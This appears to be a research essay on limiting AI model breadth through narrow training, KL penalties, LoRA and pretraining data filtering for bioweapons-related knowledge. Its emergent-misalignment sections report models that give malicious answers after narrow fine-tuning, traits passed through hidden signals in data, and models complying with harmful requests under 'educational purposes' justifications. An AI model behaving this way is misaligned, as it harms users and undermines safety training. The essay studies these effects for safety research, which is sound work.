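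These results show that a model with broad training can be extraordinarily strong in mathematics, which counts against the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that specialists should perform better. They don't show that breadth is necessary. Testing that would require training a model on only mathematics and its prerequisites, with as much computing as OpenAI used, and nobody is known to have tried.

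### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems still do best in parts of biology, where the data are very different from ordinary text. According to R&D World, the AI Index describes two models that beat larger rivals, though both are very small by the standards of modern language models. MSA Pairformer, which works on protein sequences and has 111 million weights, beat the previous leading methods on a set of protein benchmarks. GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million weights, beat a model nearly 200 times its size.

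The models they were compared with seem to have been other biological models, so these results are better evidence that a model doesn't need to be large than that it doesn't need broad training. Still, neither model had to learn about people, politics or computers to become one of the best in its field. Evolution has already tested the variants, so protein and genome sequences contain a lot of information about the task itself. A network can learn from these sequences directly, which is why a narrow system trained from scratch can lead in these fields.

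Many products that companies call specialised are fine-tuned general models. Michaud and colleagues note that developers usually make a model for one field this way, which is cheaper than training a new one from scratch. The resulting coding assistant, for example, may be better at code than the original model, but it will probably still understand most of what the original understood about other subjects.

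## Can breadth be held fixed while training continues?

A fine-tuned coding assistant keeps most of the breadth of the model it came from, but a cap on breadth also requires that the extra training leave the model's other abilities unchanged. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on how training in one field affects abilities in others, though they usually hoped those abilities would improve, or at least not decline.

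### Training only on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's solutions, after discarding those with wrong final answers. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right.

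Both copies became much better at mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On programming problems, the reinforcement-learning copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the fine-tuned copy fell to 21.9%. The fine-tuned copy also became much worse at following instructions and picked up habits from the long mathematical solutions. When the researchers asked it for a resignation email, it produced many words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

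This seemed to confirm the slogan that reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning memorises. Two later studies of the same base model complicate it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned on 20,480 problems with long solutions, but went through them eight times. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after training on mathematics alone.

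| Test | Huan and colleagues, fine-tuning | Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuning | Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Ren and colleagues, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +24.6 | +27.4 | +12.2 | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +13.7 | +4.9 | +19.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | −10.6 | +5.9 | +17.6 |
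| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −44.2 | −6.6 | +4.7 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −35.8 | −6.7 | +18.1 |

Differences in the length of training seem to explain much of the disagreement about fine-tuning. After a single pass through their data, Ren and colleagues also saw mixed results on other tests, with some small gains and some losses. As training continued, several of the scores that had fallen recovered and then rose above their original level.

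The amount of data matters too. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning may use only one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning did about as well once it used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had, roughly 138,000, even though most of them had wrong final answers.

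The base model also affects how far gains spread to other fields. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Its score for using software tools rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes, the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse, and the largest improved in many fields. If that trend continues in bigger models, a cap on breadth will become harder to keep as models improve.

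### When training in one field affects another

A little calculus shows what a perfect cap would require. Let g_A be the gradient for field A, the direction in weight space in which the model's penalty on that field rises fastest. Training on A moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction, which changes the penalty on another field B by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

If the dot product of the two subjects' gradients, g_A · g_B, is positive, practising A also improves B, and if it is negative, B gets worse. A perfect cap needs the product to stay at zero for every other subject throughout training, even though all the subjects share the same weights. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses the angle between such gradients to choose which field to train next, to increase transfer. A developer who wanted a cap could instead look for fields whose gradients are at right angles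 to those of other subjects, but could only check subjects for which they had data.

Some fields are nearly separate. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on logic brought a model to about 97% on a set of logic problems, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 100,000 correct proofs learned to solve the same kind of problem but did not improve on other tasks, which is what a cap on breadth would look like. Reinforcement learning on the same problems did improve the model's performance on other tasks, provided the reward depended on correctness.

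Gains from training on mathematics, the field in which companies train hardest, spread more widely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four fields by the minimum accuracy that the researchers could guarantee statistically. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in the other three fields, by up to 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered it by 4 points for mathematics.

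The order of training can matter too. In *When Domains Interact*, a model that trained on science and then on mathematics finished 12.9 points lower in science than one that trained on science alone. With mathematics first, it finished 2.5 points higher.

A model can also get better at mathematics without being trained on it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data which abilities will change.

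### Better use of old knowledge

A model can score better in science without having learned any science. Hou and colleagues tested a model on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects and gives up to ten options per question. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model scored 9.2%, when guessing would score about 10%. Afterwards it scored 45.7%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it law or psychology, so it must have already known much of the material and learned to reason about it, or simply to answer in a form that the test could score.

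The testing method can produce similar jumps. On a planning test called ACPBench, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% when Huan and colleagues tested it and 54.3% when Cheng and colleagues did. Most of the apparent gain in planning in Huan and colleagues' earlier study may have come from its very low starting score.

Some of the transfer does seem to be real skill. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight Qwen model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model's score on science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. The game contains no science or programming, but its solutions involve breaking a problem into parts, checking results and going back after a mistake, all of which help with both.

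Reinforcement learning may give a model new ways to solve problems, or only help it choose better among those it already had. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before reinforcement learning and another 16 after, and had another model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the earlier 16, but 16 samples are too few to show that the original model could never have used it.

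Each model also had 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved an average of 33% of problems on the first attempt, and the original solved 16%. Within 1,024 attempts, however, the original solved 90% and the trained model 83%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the models rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

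Even the BoxNet result doesn't require new strategies. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.01% chance of using a strategy on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the chance per attempt rises to 0.1%, that figure rises to about 64%. Training that makes a rare strategy ten times as common can therefore look like the discovery of a new one.

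These experiments give good evidence that capability spreads to other fields and much weaker evidence that breadth grows. This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to limit breadth. Practice in mathematics probably won't teach a model virology, but it could make the model better at using the virology it learned in pretraining. The training runs were also short, mostly a few hundred steps, and nobody has shown that much longer training in one field leaves a model's understanding of other subjects unchanged.

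### Insecure code and bad advice

Behaviour learned from a narrow task can spread even further than skill. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, and the model didn't give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the flaws.

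A journal version followed in 2026. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the journal version stressed that, unlike a model whose safeguards a user has bypassed, such a model may still refuse a directly harmful request while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result for code at OpenAI and got the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, although a reward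 carries far less information than a written example.

The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at any moment using a few features from a very large set. They built it from pretraining text and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

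The models probably learned nothing new about villains. They had read about them in pretraining, and a narrow set of examples made the models more likely to behave like villains. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence that a trait can spread, but it is little evidence of whether understanding does.

The spread has limits. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B as low in rate but broad in content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would bring out misalignment. Before training, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training prompts. Closer questions later got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.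 Training on bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when they rewrote the advice as code without changing its content. Across their tests of format, the average drop was 52.5%.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more sceptical account and calls the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment from its models permanently, but that result depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could switch the misalignment on and off repeatedly.

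A developer can't always find the source of a trait by reading the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

### Why training favours the general solution

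A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before. Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in a 2026 follow-up that this narrow solution exists, but they had to add something to the training to get it. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* explains, they used a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If *p* is the original model's probability for each answer and *q* is the new model's, one form of it is

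KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the new model reverses them. The KL divergence is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or about 0.83. It would be zero if the probabilities hadn't changed. Soligo and colleagues penalized this divergence on questions outside medicine, which kept those answers close to the original model's while the new model learned the bad medical advice.

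They then compared the narrow solution with the general one that ordinary training finds. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the medical examples better for a given size of change to the network. It was also more stable, meaning that its fit got worse more slowly when they added random noise to each solution. A general tendency to give harmful answers is apparently a simpler change than one that must switch on for medicine and off for everything else.

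There is a theory of why training might prefer simple solutions, even when they fit the data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a result about Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the data. With *n* examples, the learner favours the solution with the lower value of

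nℓ + λ ln n

Here ℓ is the average penalty per example, and λ measures complexity. A simple solution has a low λ and lies in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The noise test is a rough check for such a basin.

Suppose a simple solution has a penalty of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a more complex one has a penalty of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is favored because its total is lower, at about 179 compared with 445. The complex one has the lower total only after roughly 43,000 examples. Applying this to ordinary training requires a further assumption, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, because the usual algorithms don't weigh all the possible settings.

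Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different training schedule could lead to the narrow solution without an extra penalty. They trained on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They found no schedule that let the model fit the advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

Of the methods in these experiments, the KL penalty is the most promising way to cap a model's breadth. A developer could train a model on mathematics and penalise any change in its answers on chemistry or persuasion. But the penalty covers only the kinds of question the developer thinks to include. The effects of training on mathematics may also be harder to contain than those of training on bad medical advice. If a model gets better at mathematics by learning to check its own work, the penalty would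 require it to learn not to do so in chemistry, which might slow its progress in both.

### Freezing weights and adding new ones

It may seem that a developer could cap a model by freezing the weights it already has and training only a small new part. The most common cheap method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, already works this way. In its smallest form, it changes what a layer with weights *W* does to incoming activity *x* as follows:

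Wx → Wx + b(a · x)

Training adjusts only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, this adds 10,000 new numbers to 25 million frozen ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reviews work which reports that even a single addition of this size can cause emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA in all of their experiments, and their models misbehaved far outside the training subject.

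This happens because the new part isn't specific to any subject. The product *a* · *x* is large whenever the incoming activity points in the direction *a*, and the layer then adds *b* to its output. If *a* matches something common to all requests for advice, the addition affects all of them, and the later frozen layers process the altered activity as usual. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI strengthened the toxic persona without changing any weights.

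Adding a larger block of new neurons for mathematics would raise the same problem. The block could draw on everything the frozen layers compute, including what they represent about people or viruses, and the rest of the network could use its results. Freezing does ensure that the developer can remove the block and recover the original model. To limit what the enlarged model can do, the developer would also have to control when the block is active and what knowledge it can reach. One way to limit that knowledge could be to branch from a model trained only on filtered data.

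### What forgetting removes

Further training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This might sound useful to someone who wants a narrower model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Among copies that had learned the new skill equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities much better than the fine-tuned ones.

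The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. Suppose two answers are equally right and the model gives them 80% and 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards both equally doesn't push the model to change these proportions, whereas fine-tuning on examples that always use the second forces a large shift. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a very small network on the correct answers closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore influence how much a model forgets, but this gives little control over which subjects.

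A lower score may not mean the knowledge has gone, either. After fine-tuning on mathematics, both models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or a no. A model that knew nothing could get about half the answers right by guessing, so these models must have stopped answering in the required form. In another test, the original Qwen model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool, and it made one correct request. After reinforcement learning, it made the same request but then simulated further conversation and repeated the call, so it failed.

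The recovery that Ren and colleagues observed supports the same conclusion. Their model's scores in science and programming fell and then rose again while it trained only on the same mathematics problems. It couldn't have relearned science and programming from those problems, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fall. Misaligned models also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the effect of training on insecure code with only 200 good examples.

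A model can also forget things it should keep. Zhang and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may partly be a loss of earlier safety training, which would let patterns from pretraining return. Ren and colleagues found that all three models they tested complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on long mathematical solutions. The models often justified complying first, for example by reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after the training, compared with 6% before. The mathematics problems contained no instructions for causing harm, so the models presumably drew on what they had learned in pretraining.

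## Can filtered training data keep a subject out as models grow?

Practice in mathematics can help a model use the virology it read in pretraining, and further training rarely erases such knowledge. A developer who wants a general model that lacks a particular subject therefore has to start with the training data. Filtering that data has worked well in several experiments on fairly small models, and in most of those that compared sizes, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the filtered subject as both grew. Filtering is much less certain to work on frontier models, because a more capable model may be better at looking up the missing knowledge, learning it from scraps the filter missed, or working it out.

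### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of general language models. A training set has hundreds of millions of documents, which is too many for people to read and takes even a small AI model a long time. They therefore ran a quick check on every document and examined only the suspicious ones closely.

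1. A large language model goes through 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and extracts a list of technical terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. It passes documents with fewer than two of them, which make up about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier reads the rest. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, which included papers on the unwanted subject and papers on ordinary biology, so that it could tell the two apart.
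4. The pipeline discards a document if the classifier's score is above a chosen threshold.
5. Permitted text takes the place of the discarded documents, so the filtered model trains on as many tokens as an ordinary one.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The final stage, the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific and instructional text. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage and 9% from the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage, which restored some harmless biology.

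### What the filtered models lost

The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this one, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

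The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and they were also clearly worse than the unfiltered model in the multiple-choice format. They showed no apparent loss overall on 53 other subjects, such as law and history, and their knowledge of high-school and college biology also held up well. At this level, at least, the researchers could separate the unwanted part of biology from the rest.

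O'Brien and colleagues tested how lasting the removal was by training the finished models on the removed material for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but remained well below the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining have usually failed this kind of test within a few hundred steps. In this experiment, even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression methods, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not merely hidden. Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models had already been trained on, and they acknowledge that it isn't much training in absolute terms.

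Filtering seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour, which helps anyone trying to limit a system's breadth. When other researchers removed rude or hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without knowing anything in particular, whereas a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

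### Smaller effects at AI companies

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

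The filter left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place, so it was much less effective than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Even the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of the subject, so it is hard to tell how the filter would affect a model with good knowledge of it. Chen and colleagues reported results for only one model size, which they called medium.

OpenAI has also filtered training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying it used the same filters for hazardous knowledge on the training data for GPT-4o and for its open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They suspect the details of a filter matter a lot. Companies rarely publish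 how much data they removed or how much they spent removing it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how model size affects filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They also compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. For example, an article about hydroponic farming might include one sentence about food poisoning. A document filter must either keep that sentence or lose the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the sentence.

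Models can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in some of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of tokens with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two features connected with medicine. Its neighbours could then qualify with weaker activation, so the method caught whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less computation. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict it.

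They measured the effect as a "compute slowdown". A slowdown of 100 means that a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used a hundredth of the computing power. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering, and both figures grew with model size. The largest token-filtered model scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology but showed no drop in other subjects.

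These models could also recognise the subject they hadn't been trained on. A simple classifier using their internal activity could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, although it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the strictest version refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Rathi and Radford think recognition is easy because the model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. A system must recognise a subject to avoid it, and apparently this takes very little knowledge of the subject.

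### A growing gap can hide slow progress

A compute slowdown can grow even while the filtered model gets better at the excluded subject. As an invented example, let *C* be the computing power used for training, and suppose the penalty on medical text falls like this:

unfiltered: C^(−0.10)  filtered: C^(−0.05)

A filtered model trained with *C* then matches an unfiltered one trained with √*C*, so the slowdown is √*C*. If both developers use 100 times as much computing power, the slowdown becomes ten times larger, but the filtered model's penalty falls by about 21%.

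The real models behaved similarly. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. This growing gap helps a developer who wants a model to be much less dangerous than its unfiltered rivals. It is less useful if the model must stay below some fixed level of ability, because a large enough filtered model might still exceed that level.

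*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also reports a growing gap, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Its explanation is that a small model improves mainly by learning what any text can teach, such as grammar and common facts. As models get larger, more of their improvement on a subject comes from knowledge specific to that subject, which a filtered model has no chance to learn. The larger filtered models also regained less of the subject in retraining. However, the researchers retrained every size on the same amount of data, which was a smaller share of what the larger models had read.

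### Protein models

Most biological AI models aren't language models in the usual sense, and their makers often release the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested filtering on models that learn only from protein sequences, by filling in hidden amino acids. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

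In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest to the largest model trained on unfiltered data, the average rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. Among models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. So the gap on viral proteins grew with model size, while filtering barely reduced performance on other proteins.

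Retroviruses accounted for most of the damage, though, probably because the unfiltered models had learned the most about them. Filtering hardly changed the models' ability to rank mutations in some other viral families. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected some of the differences.

They tested how much retraining it took to restore the lost performance. The amount grew with model size, both in total and as a share of the original training, but even for the largest model it cost less than $80 in rented computing time. They conclude that filtering alone isn't a lasting safeguard for models of this kind, whose data are mostly public.

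### Training against the subject

A filter takes a subject out of the data but gives the model no reason to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added such a reason. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, and trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of their training algorithm, the two kinds of step are

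ordinary: θ → θ − η g_kept
suppressing: θ → θ + cη g_medical

Here θ are the weights, η is the step size, and *c* sets how strongly medical text is suppressed. Each *g* is the gradient for one kind of text, permitted or medical. An ordinary step moves the weights down the gradient for permitted text, and a suppressing step moves them up the gradient for medical text.

The suppressing step also makes the model worse at any subject whose gradient points in a similar direction. At every model size, it reduced performance on biology more than filtering alone did, but it hardly changed general text prediction. The extra loss in biology was fairly small in the largest model, for which the researchers used a weaker setting.

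To see how lasting the effect was, they counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Compared with filtering alone, suppression tripled that number at 113 million weights and multiplied it by 20 at 1.03 billion. With suppression, the larger model still caught up after only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of what it had already trained on.

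O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea, adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering. One difference is that Glarou and Jaggi never specified what the model should predict in place of the right answer. When they compared several ways to suppress the subject, those that specified a replacement did worse.

### How the results compare

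The experiments that tested several sizes mostly agree that the gap grows, but disagree about how lasting it is.

| Experiment | Number of weights | Gap to unfiltered model as size grows | Retraining needed as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | One size only | One size only |
| Chen and colleagues | One medium size | One size only | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grows | Shrinks as a share of pretraining |
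| *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* | 50 million to 5 billion | Grows | Seems to grow |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Grows | Grows |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Roughly constant | Roughly constant |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Grows up to 521 million, then dips at a weaker setting | Grows |

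The researchers may disagree about the gap partly because they measured it differently. Glarou and Jaggi report the difference between two penalties, while Rathi and Radford convert the difference into computing power. Large models need much more computing power than small ones to reduce the penalty by the same amount, so a constant difference in penalty can appear as a growing slowdown.

The amounts of retraining are even harder to compare. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo filtering alone, whereas 300 million weren't enough in *Deep Ignorance*. But Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can probably get better at that by picking up style and vocabulary, long before it has learned many facts. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about particular facts, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

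These models are all far below the frontier. The largest has 6.9 billion weights, and its developers stopped training it once the unfiltered version answered half of the weapons-related questions correctly.

### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right way to guard against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject would protect against misuse even if someone tricked the model or stole its weights.

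But removing only information directly related to such weapons, he wrote, had little effect on what Anthropic's models could do in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. It might have worked with more research, but probably only if Anthropic removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the extra safety was worth it. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of material too, but found that this didn't give enough assurance. It chose to rely on classifiers that screen requests and answers.

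Wei limited his conclusion to these weapons. He didn't rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers on how people plan to control AI systems, or filtering out subjects that have few beneficial uses.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, was glad that Wei had shared this but didn't think it settled much. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filters were and how much dangerous knowledge they had removed compared with neighbouring harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the company had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and what had replaced the removed documents. In his own project, replacing filtered documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

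O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid much of the conflict with science. A company could train one model on filtered data and offer it to more than 99% of users. It could then train a copy on the removed material and give that copy only to registered users, such as biologists. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. O'Brien's plan would produce two models, though the company would have to train the second one further and keep it secure.

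O'Brien's and Wei's evidence conflicts less than it seems to. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was broad, removing about one document in twelve, so its success is consistent with Wei's report that narrow filtering does little. O'Brien and Wei differ on how much useful science a broad filter destroys, and neither has published the evidence that would settle this. O'Brien's models kept their school and college biology, but Anthropic's customers include researchers who need far more than that. The theorems on what a competent agent must know also suggest that dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge at the research level, since long-range work on vaccines requires detailed knowledge of viruses.

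### Looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could use knowledge that it was given only in the prompt. They made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, because they knew enough English and general biology to find and use facts they had never learned.

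Circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject, stopped models from using the summaries. It also worked on filtered models, so a developer could combine it with filtering. Even the combination failed when the researchers retrained the model on the removed material and then supplied the summary.

Finding an answer in a summary is much easier than carrying out a project, which would require the model to know what to search for, judge which sources to trust, and combine them. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could use that tool directly, so the model may add little. This was a reasonable point about their 6.9-billion-weight models, but it is much weaker for a frontier agent, which can read hundreds of papers in the time a person takes to read one.

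Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post argued that even if a filter left the model knowing nothing about a subject, the developer would still have to stop it from looking the subject up, either by training it not to or by monitoring it. The participant asked why a developer would filter at all if either method worked well enough.

Filtering can make monitoring easier. A model that doesn't know a subject must search, read and reason at length to answer a question that a model trained on the subject could answer in a sentence. Rathi and Radford expect this to give a monitoring system much more to examine. A company that controls access to its model can also decide what the model may read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users a version connected to a database on the restricted subject. Neither measure helps once the weights are public, because anyone running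 the model can choose its tools and switch off the monitoring.

Tools could also reverse the trend in the filtering experiments. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all tested what their models had stored in their weights. If larger models are better at using what they read, the gap could shrink in open-book tests as models grow, even if it widens in closed-book ones.

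### What the filter misses

A filter that misses even a small share of the documents on a subject can leave many in the training data. Suppose a training set has a million documents on the unwanted subject and the filter catches 99% of them. The model will still be trained on 10,000, about two-fifths as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining. If the training set grows tenfold and the filter gets no better, 100,000 will remain.

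Rathi and Radford tested this by deliberately mislabeling some tokens. When a filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removed anything remotely medical. This took out almost all of the medical material but only part of the rest, and a large enough model could learn the other subjects from what remained. But the lower threshold made the models somewhat worse at everything.

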